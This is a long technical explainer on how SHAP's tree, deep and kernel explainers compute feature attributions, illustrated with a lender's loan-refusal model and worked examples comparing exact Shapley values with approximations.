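For f = A AND B, only the leaf that stores 1 matters, and our applicant passes both of its tests. Background rows with neither problem fail both tests, so A and B get ½ each. The row with only high debt fails the test on A, so A gets 1 and B gets 0. For the row with only a missed payment, A gets 0 and B gets 1. Rows with both problems contribute nothing. The average for the missed payment is (49 × ½ + 1)/100 = 0.255, which is the marginal value given earlier, and the average for debt is the same.

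A hybrid of the applicant and the background row can reach some leaves that neither reaches alone. If one feature is in X and one is in Z, the first gets c/2 and the second gets −c/2. These cancel in the total, but the leaf still moves credit from one feature to the other. A tree's arbitrary outputs for unrealistic hybrids can therefore affect marginal SHAP values.

The algorithm doesn't need to visit every leaf either. When the applicant and the background row take the same branch, it follows only that branch. When they take different branches on a feature it has already placed in X or Z, it follows the applicant if the feature is in X and the row if it is in Z. It explores both branches only when they differ on a new feature. The total time is at most of order T × L × M, where M is the number of background rows. Laberge and Pequignot also extend the method to treat several yes-or-no columns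 made from one original column as a single player, which SHAP didn't support when they wrote.

### Two trees for one function

A second tree could test debt first and then missed payments. It gives every applicant the same output as the first tree, but the two features swap path-dependent values.

| Method | v(∅) | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A,B}) | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
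| Path-dependent, A tested first | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.015 |
| Path-dependent, B tested first | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.495 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.255 | 0.255 |

The path-dependent rows mix conditional and marginal values. In the first tree, v({A}) is the conditional value because the training share at the test on B counts only people who had missed a payment. But v({B}) is the marginal value because the share at the root counts everyone, whatever their debt. The order of the tests determines which kind of value each feature gets.

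Here that order is arbitrary, because the data are symmetrical and both first splits are equally good. The training software might break the tie by the order of the columns. Column order would then determine the main reason for the refusal, if the lender has to give the applicant one.

Path-dependent SHAP can give debt credit even when f = A, which ignores debt. If the tree has a single test on A, the path-dependent values are 0.5 for A and 0 for debt, the same as marginal SHAP. If the tree instead tests debt at the root and then A on both branches, they become 0.26 and 0.24, the same as the conditional values. The debt test is redundant, but a random forest can produce trees like this because it considers only a random selection of features at each split. The interventional values are 0.5 and 0 for both trees.

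Filom and colleagues built a similar pair of trees with two continuous features. The trees compute the same function, and their first splits reduce the variance of the output by nearly the same amount, so training could plausibly produce either. For 27% of the data, the path-dependent values of the two features are about −0.43 and −0.31 in one tree and −0.33 and −0.41 in the other, so which feature ranks as more important depends on the tree. The marginal values are −0.38 and −0.36 for both trees.

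Filom and colleagues show that path-dependent values don't, in general, converge to marginal or conditional SHAP, however large the training set. The tree that tests A first records that 50 people had no missed payment, but not how many of them had high debt, because it has no test for debt there. Marginal SHAP depends on that number, and more training data wouldn't supply it. Filom and colleagues prove that marginal values for a tree depend on probabilities over a full grid, formed by extending every split across the whole input space, while path-dependent values use only the shares in the tree's own regions and combine them differently. The two algorithms agree when the features are independent.

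An ensemble can reduce the problem. If half its trees test A first and half test B first, the path-dependent values average 0.255 each in this example. But an even split isn't guaranteed, and software that always breaks ties the same way would make one less likely.

### Which algorithm runs, and what "exact" refers to

In an older version of SHAP's documentation, the interventional algorithm is the default, and the path-dependent one is used when the user supplies no background data. SHAP now lists the default as "auto", which presumably keeps that rule. If so, a user who passes only a model would get path-dependent values without having asked for them. In shapiq, another open-source package for Shapley values, the path-dependent algorithm is the default, and the user has to choose the interventional one by name. Anyone who reports SHAP values for a tree model should therefore say which algorithm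 produced them.

SHAP's documentation describes Tree SHAP as a "fast and exact method to estimate SHAP values". The path-dependent algorithm is exact in the sense that it returns the true Shapley values of the game defined by the tree and its training counts. The interventional algorithm returns the true marginal SHAP values for the background rows supplied. If those rows are a sample of past applicants, the result only estimates the values for the whole population.

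The mean squared error of that estimate is inversely proportional to the number of background rows, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rows. For f = A AND B, a random sample of 100 rows gives a value that is typically off by about 0.026, or a tenth of the true 0.255. With 1,000 rows the error is about 0.008. The two features' true values are equal, but in roughly seven out of ten samples of 100 rows, the two rare kinds of applicant (those with just one of the problems) appear in unequal numbers, which gives one feature a slightly higher value. Filom and colleagues report that SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows, and that Lundberg and colleagues used 200 in their experiments.

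With CatBoost models, a lender can calculate marginal SHAP values without a background sample. Every node at the same level of a CatBoost tree applies the same test, so the leaves form a complete grid and their training counts give the probabilities needed for the calculation. Filom and colleagues use these to calculate the marginal values for every leaf in advance and store them in a table. Explaining an applicant's prediction then only requires looking up one leaf per tree. The error depends on the size of the whole training set.

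### The case for path-dependent values

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that path-dependent values can differ between equivalent trees, but say they are the most widely used variant in practice because they are quick to compute. For an ensemble of 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, T × L × D² is about 1.2 million. The interventional algorithm's figure is 3.2 million with 100 background rows and 32 million with 1,000. These figures give orders of magnitude rather than running times, but they show why a large background sample requires much more computation.

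Path-dependent values also require no data beyond the model file, which helps a lender that has bought a tree model but can't see the loan applications it was trained on. Since the counts cover every training row, the values avoid the error that a small background sample would add.

The argument from speed has become weaker. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) introduced Woodelf, an algorithm that turns the trees and the whole background dataset into a single logical formula. With 3 million rows to explain, 5 million background rows and 127 features, it computed all the interventional values in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes. At Woodelf's speed, a lender could use its entire training set as background data instead of accepting sampling error to save time. Wettenstein and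 colleagues warn that Woodelf's preparatory step grows exponentially with tree depth, which makes it impractical for very deep trees. shapiq supports Woodelf as an optional add-on for large datasets.

### Faster path-dependent algorithms

Path-dependent values have also become faster to compute, mainly because of a different formula for the Shapley value. Suppose each other feature is known with probability p, independently of the rest. A feature's expected contribution is then a polynomial in p, and its Shapley value is the average of that polynomial over all p from 0 to 1. In the tree that tests A first, the missed payment contributes 0.49 if debt is unknown and 0.5 if debt is known. Its expected contribution is 0.49 + 0.01p, which averages 0.495. This is linear in p, so evaluating it once, at p = ½, gives the exact Shapley value.

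Longer paths produce curves that need more points. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, chooses the points and their weights so that the result is exact with half as many points as the path has features, rounded up. Li, Yu and Low (2026) were the first to apply it to trees, in *TreeGrad-Ranker*. Wettenstein and colleagues then found that eight points were enough in all their tests, even for paths with up to 48 features, because the remaining error was smaller than the rounding error of the output.

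They compared their version with the existing TreeSHAP code on 12 XGBoost models, explaining 1,000 rows with each. It was between 1.06 and 10.59 times faster on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. For a 1,000-tree model of census incomes, the time fell from 7.8 seconds to 1.3. Small models took a few thousandths of a second with either version. The gains were larger for interactions between pairs of features, which were computed up to 58 times faster. XGBoost has adopted the new code, and SHAP's tree explainer uses it automatically when computing path-dependent values for an XGBoost model.

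*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other models whose outputs are sums of products, including some survival models and kernel methods. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the algorithm calculates in advance how many points it needs to keep every attribution within ε of its true value. The paper calls such a result "ε-exact", but the guarantee doesn't cover rounding errors or any error from using a sample of background rows.

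On forests trained to classify text, QuadraSHAP was about 7 to 30 times faster than SHAP's own code, with the smallest gain on the shallowest forest. It was also faster than the GPU version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of 18 tests, by a factor of about 5.5 on average. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute that gap to how the programs organize the work, since both evaluate essentially the same formula for trees. QuadraSHAP was slower only on a forest of 32 trees in the largest batch, so the average may be a poor guide for a lender that explains many applicants at once with a large ensemble.

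A related algorithm in *qshap* (2026) divides a CatBoost model's R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains, among its features. It measures each feature's importance over a whole dataset and took less time to run than training the model.

### Rounding errors in deep trees

The original TreeSHAP is exact in theory, but in deep trees rounding errors can swamp the answer because the algorithm adds and subtracts large terms that nearly cancel. Wettenstein and colleagues found that it became unstable beyond a depth of 32. Mohammadi and colleagues checked whether attributions for text-classification forests up to 100 levels deep added up to the prediction minus the average. On the deep forests, SHAP's sums were off by around 10⁹, and those from Linear TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm from 2022, by at least 10¹⁸⁶. QuadraSHAP's sums stayed within 10⁻¹³ of the correct value.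 These large errors did not occur in a forest limited to 20 levels.

Boosted trees for loan decisions are usually much shallower, but a random forest with no depth limit may not be. The lender can run the same check by adding up the attributions for a few applicants. The check won't reveal a background sample that is too small or values that depend on the order of the tests, because the attributions add up correctly in both cases.

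## How does the deep explainer work, and how far off can it be?

SHAP's deep explainer estimates marginal SHAP values for neural networks. It is fast because it needs only a few passes through the network for each comparison, instead of a run for every coalition of features. Unlike the tree explainer's algorithms, it is exact only in special cases. Its attributions can add up to the correct total even when the values for individual features are wrong.

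A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

### Comparison with a reference input

The deep explainer builds on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017. DeepLIFT runs the network on the applicant and on a reference input, which the user chooses to represent typical or uninformative values. It records how much each neuron's value differs between the two runs, then divides the difference in the final output among the features.

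Suppose the lender's network is a single neuron that computes a risk score, ReLU(2A + B − 1), where A is again a missed payment and B is high debt. The applicant has both problems, and the reference applicant has neither. DeepLIFT works with multipliers. A multiplier is an input's contribution divided by the change in that input. For a weighted sum, it is just the weight. For a nonlinear function, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule sets it to the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input:

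- The weighted sum is −1 for the reference and 2 for the applicant, a rise of 3, of which A accounts for 2 and B for 1.
- ReLU turns −1 into 0 and leaves 2 as it is, so the output rises by 2.
- The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 2/3.
- A gets 2 × 2/3 = 1.33, and B gets 1 × 2/3 = 0.67.

The exact Shapley values for the same comparison are different.

| Order of joining | Output at each stage | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
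|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, then A | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0 |

The averages are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Both pairs add up to 2, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the error.

The error comes from the bend in the ReLU, which is flat below zero and has a slope of 1 above it. Adding B first moves the weighted sum from −1 to 0, where the ReLU is flat, so B gets no credit. Adding B after A moves the sum from 1 to 2, so B gets full credit. Rescale applies the average slope between −1 and 2 to both features, regardless of order.

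### Passing credit back through the layers

In a deeper network, the explainer works backward from the output to the features, multiplying the multipliers layer by layer. If a feature affects the output by several routes, the explainer adds the products for all of them. This is like the chain rule in calculus, with multipliers instead of slopes. Lundberg and Lee adapted this procedure into Deep SHAP by defining the multipliers in terms of SHAP values for small components of the network.

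Adding a second neuron that computes ReLU(h − 1), where h is the output of the lender's first neuron, gives a two-layer network. Between the reference and the applicant, h rises from 0 to 2 and the final output rises from 0 to 1, so the new multiplier is ½. The attributions fall to 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. But the exact values are 0.5 each, because the two-layer network outputs 1 only if both problems are present.

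Using exact Shapley values for the first layer would give 0.75 and 0.25 (half of 1.5 and half of 0.5), which are further from the truth than Rescale's figures. The general reason is that the chain rule doesn't hold for Shapley values (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*).

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) proves that the total credit is still correct at every layer. Each step back through the network divides all of a neuron's credit among that neuron's inputs, so the total stays correct however badly the steps divide it.

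### One reference or many

Lundberg and Lee's original version used a single reference, the average of the background inputs. In the lender's records, that average is 0.5 for missed payments and 0.5 for high debt. The one-neuron network gives this average input a score of 0.5, so the attributions for our applicant add up to 1.5. They should add up to 1.01, because the average score of the real applicants is 0.99.

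Marginal SHAP averages single-baseline results, so Chen and colleagues corrected the procedure by running DeepLIFT against each background row separately and averaging the attributions. An average reference gives the same result only for linear models. For the lender, the corrected procedure gives 0.673 for the missed payment and 0.337 for the debt. These now add up to the correct total, but the exact values are 0.755 and 0.255, so the missed payment still gets too little and the debt too much.

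A single reference can also hide features. Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier's predictions for pictures of black objects, using an all-black image as the reference. Black pixels received almost no credit because they matched the reference, even where they formed the object. With 1,000 random training images as references, these pixels received a large share of the credit.

### How far off Rescale can be

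Chen and colleagues describe DeepLIFT's rules as partition approximations. For a neuron that applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, such a rule sorts the inputs into groups, computes each group's exact Shapley value, and divides that value among the group's inputs in proportion to their parts of the weighted sum. The Rescale rule puts all the inputs into one group. That group's Shapley value is the whole change in the output, so each input's share depends only on the proportional division. In the one-neuron example, the rule splits the change of 2 in the ratio 2 to 1.

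DeepLIFT has another rule, RevealCancel, which separates inputs that push the weighted sum up from inputs that don't. It helps when features offset each other. For example, in ReLU(A − C), let A be 1 for a missed payment and C be 1 for a long-standing account. An applicant with both has the same weighted sum as someone with neither, so Rescale, as Chen and colleagues define it, gives both features 0. The exact values are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for C. RevealCancel gives these values because each feature is in its own group. It doesn't help with ReLU(2A + B − 1), because both features push the sum up and so share a group.

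More groups would give a better approximation, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with their number. With one group per feature, the calculation for a single neuron would again be the full Shapley sum.

The error can be large even for one neuron. All four networks below output 1 if the applicant has both problems and 0 otherwise. Since A and B can only be 0 or 1, the networks give the same output for every possible input, and the exact Shapley values of A and B are 0.5 each in all four.

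| Network | Rescale, missed payment | Rescale, high debt |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(A + B − 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(2A + B − 2) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| ReLU(9A + B − 9) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| ReLU(A + 9B − 9) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Larger weights can push one feature's share arbitrarily close to 1. As with path-dependent values for trees, the main reason given for a refusal can depend on how training happened to build the function. Averaging over the lender's background data doesn't remove the problem. For the third network it gives 0.451 and 0.059, although both features should get 0.255. These weights are extreme, and the example doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way.

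### When the method is exact

Deep SHAP gives exact marginal values for the supplied background rows if every layer is linear. A ReLU network that isn't linear overall can still be linear for the comparison between an applicant and one background row. This happens if no mixture of their feature values moves any neuron's input across zero, and the Rescale rule then makes no error. The attributions are also exact if the applicant and the row differ in only one feature, since that feature gets the whole difference.

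When a background row resembles the applicant, fewer neurons can switch on or off between the two, so the comparison is more likely to be nearly exact. Rows very unlike the applicant are more likely to give inaccurate attributions, and a background sample drawn from all past applicants will contain many of them. The lender could use a narrower sample, but that would change what the attributions measure. In a mortality model, Chen and colleagues found that sex mattered for a 74-year-old man compared with the general population, but not compared with other older men.

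### What each layer requires

The explainer also needs a suitable rule for every operation in the network. Weighted sums, including convolutions and average pooling, pass contributions through exactly. The Rescale rule handles functions of a single number, such as ReLU or tanh. For max pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers, Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm that finds exact Shapley values in time proportional to the square of the number of inputs.

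Attention, the central operation in transformer networks, is harder. It multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, so the rules for fixed-weight sums and functions of one number don't cover it. A product has a simple Shapley rule, in which each factor gets its own change times the average of the other factor's two values. Attention also uses softmax, a function of many numbers, which needs its own rule. An explainer that lacks one of these rules and uses the ordinary slope instead will usually get the wrong total. The sum check can catch this error, so it is worth running on any network with unusual layers.

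### Scores that feed into other scores

The method works on one component at a time, so the components don't all have to be neural networks, or even belong to the same company. Chen and colleagues use the interventional tree algorithm for components made of trees and exact formulas for linear ones, and pass credit from one component to the next.

This could help a lender whose own model uses scores from outside vendors. Chen and colleagues simulated this with data on home equity credit applications. A tree model produced a fraud score, a neural network produced a credit score, and the lender's tree model used both scores and its own data. Explaining only the lender's model showed that the two scores mattered a great deal, but an applicant would learn very little from that. Deep SHAP traced the credit score's share back to inputs such as the number of months since the last delinquency.

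The companies don't have to share their models. The bank sends each vendor the credit assigned to its score, and the vendor divides that credit among its inputs and returns the result. But every vendor has to cooperate and use the same background applicants.

Chen and colleagues tested the attributions by replacing the five highest-ranked features and measuring how the output changed. Deep SHAP did about as well as the best sampling methods and was several orders of magnitude faster. The test shows that these features affect the output, but not that the attributions are close to the exact Shapley values. For high-stakes decisions, which could well include loan refusals, Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be better to run a method with stronger guarantees to completion or use an interpretable model.

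### Measured error

In 2019, Ancona and colleagues compared DeepLIFT's attributions with Shapley values while introducing a competitor, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). DASP relies on a Shapley value being an average over coalition sizes. In the one-neuron example, the missed payment contributes 1 to a coalition of size zero and 2 to a coalition of size one, so its Shapley value is 1.5.

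With many features, there are too many coalitions of each size to evaluate them all. DASP treats a random coalition of a given size as a random input, approximates each neuron's weighted sum by a normal distribution, and passes the mean and variance through the layers. For N features, it needs on the order of N² evaluations instead of 2ᴺ, and fewer if it skips some coalition sizes.

The comparison used three networks:

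- **Parkinson's disease:** The network predicted the severity of symptoms from 18 features. Ancona and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for 100 test cases, with 262,144 evaluations for each.
- **DNA sequences:** The network looked for short patterns in sequences of 200 letters. Ancona and colleagues estimated the Shapley values by sampling coalitions until the results settled.
- **Handwritten digits:** The network classified images of 784 pixels. Sampling the Shapley values for 50 images took about four hours.

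DASP came closer to the Shapley values than either of DeepLIFT's rules in all three tests. Ancona and colleagues conclude that methods like DeepLIFT are "fast but coarse" approximations. On the DNA network, the best of these methods used Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer, which fits the view that treating positive and negative contributions as two separate groups improves the estimates.

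All the tests used a single reference of zeros, for which Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are equivalent. The tests therefore don't show how much error remains when Deep SHAP averages over many background rows. Errors from different rows might partly cancel, although they don't in the lender's example.

Another line of research changes the network instead of the explainer. HarsanyiNet (2023), for example, is a network designed to compute Shapley values for its own predictions in a single forward pass. This does not help a lender whose network is already in use.

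### Exact values for small networks

Exact SHAP values for ordinary networks have recently become easier to compute. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses techniques from neural network verification, which proves what a network can and can't output over a whole range of inputs. The algorithm computes lower and upper bounds that are guaranteed to contain the marginal SHAP value, then tightens them until they meet or the user stops it.

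For ReLU(2A + B − 1), the algorithm first bounds the missed payment's SHAP value by considering all coalitions of the other features together, letting B be anything between 0 and 1. The output is then between 1 and 2 with the missed payment and 0 without it, so the SHAP value must be between 1 and 2. This range still includes Rescale's 1.33. Next, the algorithm splits the coalitions into those without B, where the missed payment contributes exactly 1, and those with B, where it contributes exactly 2. Each group has half the Shapley weight, so both bounds become 1.5.

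In larger networks, the algorithm keeps splitting groups in this way, starting with those that add most to the gap between the bounds. If a group fixes s features, r of them as known, its share of the Shapley weight is

r! (s − r)! / (s + 1)!

so the algorithm never has to list the coalitions in it. It can stop splitting a group as soon as the bounds within it coincide, as they do wherever the network is linear. For a fully linear model, the very first bounds are exact. In the worst case the number of groups still grows exponentially with the number of features.

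Boetius and colleagues explained ten cases from each of several datasets, with 100 background rows and a time limit of 600 seconds. The table gives median times on a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. "Within 10%" means every SHAP value was known to plus or minus 10% of the network's output.

| Data | Features | Hidden layers | All coalitions, one by one | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, exact |
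|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 1 of 8 neurons | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 1 of 8 | No result | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | 3 of 64 | No result | 127 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | 2 of 32 | No result | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2 of 32 | No result | 49 s | No result |
| Annealing | 38 | 2 of 32 | No result | 269 s | No result |
| Sonar | 60 | 2 of 32 | No result | 13 s | No result |

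Trying every coalition was faster for up to 20 features. Beyond that, the standard program for doing so ran out of memory, while Verified SHAP gave exact values for up to 25 features. With 60 features, most attributions may be smaller than 10% of the output, so the bounds may not show whether they are positive or negative. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, the algorithm couldn't find tight bounds.

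Running time also depends on the network's size and architecture. On the mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of between 1 and 32,768 neurons, and the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. They think this is because the larger networks had learned much the same decision boundary. Computing exact values took 25 seconds with ReLU as the nonlinear function but 670 seconds with tanh. A network with residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, took 199 seconds.

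The algorithm found exact values for an image of a handwritten digit in 34 seconds by treating an 8 × 8 grid of patches as 64 features. That is more than the 25 features it handled on tabular data, but the image task was easier in one respect because it used a single reference of zeros, and many coalitions had the same value. None of the networks in the experiments used attention.

Boetius and colleagues used their exact values to measure the errors of several sampling methods, but not of Deep SHAP. A lender with a small network could make that comparison itself. Verified SHAP takes about two minutes per case on the credit default data, which is too slow to explain every refusal, but the lender could run it on a few dozen and measure how far the deep explainer's attributions are from the exact ones. The width of the first bounds correlates strongly with the number of splits the algorithm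 will need, so the lender could use it to tell early on whether a network is likely to be too difficult.

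## How does the kernel explainer work from queries alone?

SHAP's kernel explainer estimates marginal SHAP values without using the model's internals. It sends the model many artificial inputs and fits a linear regression to the outputs. Its main drawback is that accurately explaining one refusal can take more than 100,000 queries.

### From coalitions to attributions

Lundberg and Lee introduced the method as Kernel SHAP. To explain one applicant's score, the program repeats four steps:

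1. Draw a coalition S.
2. For each background row, build a hybrid input with the applicant's values for the features in S and the row's values for the rest.
3. Query the model on each hybrid.
4. Average the answers over the background rows to get v(S).

It then fits a linear regression with one row per coalition. The columns record which features belong to the coalition (1 if a feature is known, 0 if not), and the coefficients are the attributions φ₁ to φₙ. The regression minimizes

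Σ w(S) × [ v(∅) + Σ φᵢ − v(S) ]²

where the inner sum runs over the features in S. The weight function, or kernel, is

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

Here C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. With four features, each coalition of one or three features has a weight of 0.25, and each coalition of two has a weight of 0.125. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight because they come closest to showing what one feature does alone, or what happens when only that feature is missing.

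The weight formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions. Lundberg and Lee treat these two weights as infinite, which forces the fit to match both payoffs exactly, so the attributions must add up to v(N) − v(∅). A program can avoid infinite numbers by building this constraint into the equations.

With many features, the program can only evaluate a sample of the coalitions. If it draws each coalition S with probability proportional to w(S), every draw counts equally in the regression, because the weight already determines how often S is drawn.

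### A worked example

Suppose the vendor's risk score is AB + C, where A is 1 for a missed payment, B is 1 for high debt, and C is 1 for a recent bankruptcy. The applicant has all three problems and scores 2. The background data consist of one reference applicant, who has none of these problems and scores 0. With three features, every coalition of one or two features has a weight of 1/3.

| Coalition | v(S) | Value of the linear fit |
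|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | 0.5 |
| {B} | 0 | 0.5 |
| {C} | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 |
| {A, C} | 1 | 1.5 |
| {B, C} | 1 | 1.5 |

The regression gives 0.5 to the missed payment, 0.5 to the debt and 1 to the bankruptcy. These are the exact Shapley values. The bankruptcy adds 1 regardless of which other features are present, while the missed payment and the debt equally split the 1 that they add only when both are present.

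The linear fit is off by 0.5 for four of the six coalitions, because no linear function can reproduce the interaction between A and B. The attributions are still exact, so a poor fit to the coalitions does not mean that Kernel SHAP has the wrong values.

### Why the full regression is exact

At the minimum, the derivative of the weighted error has to satisfy one equation for each feature. Subtracting the equation for feature j from the one for feature i removes every coalition that contains both or neither. By symmetry, the attributions of all other features cancel too, which leaves

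φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ]

where the sum runs over the coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. Subtracting one Shapley value from another, using Shapley's own formula, gives the same expression. The regression and the Shapley values therefore agree on the difference between any two features. They also agree on the total, because of the sum constraint, so they must agree on every feature.

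In the example, the formula compares A with C in two situations, each with a weight of ½. The difference v({A}) − v({C}) is −1 when nothing else is known, and v({A, B}) − v({B, C}) is 0 when B is known. A's attribution is therefore 0.5 lower than C's.

### LIME and mimic models also fit something simple

Kernel SHAP derives directly from LIME, which fits a linear model around one prediction. LIME also switches parts of the input on and off. For text, it sets a removed word's count to zero, and for images it replaces a patch with the average of the neighboring pixels. It gives more weight to the altered inputs closest to the original, and it can add a penalty that keeps the explanation short. Lundberg and Lee describe these choices as heuristic. They prove that the regression returns Shapley values with the weights above and no penalty, but not with LIME's usual settings.

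An exaggerated version of LIME's weighting shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the regression gives weight only to the applicant's own input and the three inputs that each lack one feature, and its intercept is free. Removing any one problem lowers the score from 2 to 1, so each feature gets a coefficient of 1. The coefficients add up to 3, so the intercept must be −1 to give the applicant's score of 2. Each coefficient shows how much fixing that problem alone would lower the score, whereas the SHAP values divide the whole gap between this applicant and the reference.

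Kernel SHAP's regression can't score a new applicant the way a mimic model trained on many applicants' scores can, because it is fitted to one applicant and its columns record only whether each feature was known, not its value. A known debt would appear as 1 whether it was $5,000 or $50,000. The explainer fits a new regression for every refusal and uses only its coefficients.

### Counting the queries

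Each coalition takes one query per background row, so the total number of queries is roughly the number of coalitions times the number of rows. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) tested several estimators on breast cancer data with 30 features, using 2,281 coalitions and 50 background rows. With those settings, explaining one patient's prediction from a black-box model would take 2,281 × 50 = 114,050 queries. The full calculation would take far more, since 30 features form more than a billion coalitions.

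If a vendor's model had 30 features and answered each query in a millisecond, one explanation using 50 background rows would take almost two minutes. At one cent per score, it would cost about $1,140. With 1,000 background rows, the time and cost would both be 20 times higher.

A lender could replace the background data with a single average applicant and need only one query per coalition. As with the deep explainer, though, an average reference is reliable only for linear models.

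### Bias and variance

When the program samples coalitions at random, two runs on the same applicant can give different attributions and even rank the features differently.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, examined whether these errors average out. The regression's solution depends on a matrix, which records how often features appear together in coalitions, and a vector, which combines the coalitions with their payoffs. Kernel SHAP estimates both from the same sample. Its results converge to the right values as the sample grows, but nobody had shown them to be unbiased, meaning correct on average for a sample of a given size. The matrix doesn't depend on the model and can be calculated exactly, so Covert and Lee built a version that estimates only the vector, and proved that it is unbiased.

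The unbiased version was worse. Over 250 runs on one prediction from census income data, variance accounted for almost all the error of both versions, and the original had virtually no bias and much lower variance. An additive model such as A + B + C shows why. A linear function fits every payoff, so the original regression recovers the model's coefficients exactly from any sample with enough different coalitions. The unbiased version still has sampling error because its exact matrix doesn't match the sampled coalitions.

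Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show more generally, in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, that the leading error of many Shapley estimators depends on how the program draws coalitions and on the gap between the payoff v and a simpler function that stands in for it. The unbiased version uses zero as the stand-in, so the whole payoff contributes to the error. With ordinary regression, only the part that a linear function can't capture contributes.

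Covert and Lee also give a stopping rule. The program samples coalitions until the largest standard error is below a chosen share, say 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so if the largest error is 4% of the gap after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 1% will take about 16,000. The same calculation provides confidence intervals. Unlike the bounds from Verified SHAP, these hold only with a stated probability. Even an error of 1% of the gap may be too large to rank two features with nearly equal attributions.

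### Why sampling in pairs helps

The most effective improvement to Kernel SHAP is to pair each coalition the program draws with its complement, which contains all the other features.

If the program has drawn only {A} for the earlier score, AB + C, the regression gives the missed payment 0 because v({A}) is 0. The sum constraint leaves 2 for the debt and the bankruptcy together, but the sample doesn't determine how to split it. Suppose the program also draws the complement, {B, C}. Its payoff is 1, so B and C together should get 1, which would leave 1 for the missed payment. The two rows have equal weight, so least squares gives the missed payment 0.5, the correct value. The two coalitions measure what the missed payment adds when it joins first and when it joins last.

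Covert and Lee compared how many samples each version needed to reach the same error, using 100 cases from each of four datasets. The table shows these numbers relative to the original version with pairs, which is set to 1.

| Version | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, in pairs | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
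| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, in pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairs made the original version about nine times faster on average. The gain was smallest on the gene data, where the model was a logistic regression. The other three models were boosted trees, which can contain stronger interactions.

Fumagalli and Butler's paper gives a general explanation. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them:

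v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(N∖S) ] / 2

The even part has no effect on Shapley values, because every coalition where adding a feature raises the even part has a mirror-image coalition with the same Shapley weight where adding it lowers the even part by the same amount. A complete pair lets the regression separate the two parts, so the even part no longer adds noise to the attributions. For AB + C, the odd part is −1 + ½A + ½B + C, which is linear and has the Shapley values as its coefficients.

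This works so well because the score has no interaction among three features. If the score were the product ABC, each feature's Shapley value would be ⅓, but the pair {A} and {B, C} alone would give A the value ½. Correcting this error would require more pairs.

Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement doesn't always help, because each pair takes two evaluations. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) proves that, for unbiased estimators, pairing reduces the error if the product of the two payoffs is positive on average. A risk score between 0 and 1 meets this condition unless one of the two payoffs is always zero. Log-odds may not, because they can be positive or negative. In Fumagalli and colleagues' experiments with regression estimators, sampling without pairs did worse on every dataset.

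### Leverage SHAP and its guarantee

Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities can also be improved. With 30 features, it takes 26% of its sample from coalitions of one feature or all but one. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, instead sample by leverage, a measure of how much one row can influence a regression. They prove that all coalitions of the same size have the same leverage, equal to 1 divided by the number of coalitions of that size. Their method, Leverage SHAP, can therefore pick a size at random and then a coalition of that size, so only 7% of its sample comes from the smallest and largest coalitions. It then reweights the rows so that the regression still estimates the Shapley values.

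Musco and Witter prove that the number of coalitions needed is of order

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

With that many, the weighted squared error of the fit is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible, with probability 1 − δ. The attributions then satisfy

Σ (estimated φᵢ − φᵢ)² ≤ ε γ Σ φᵢ²

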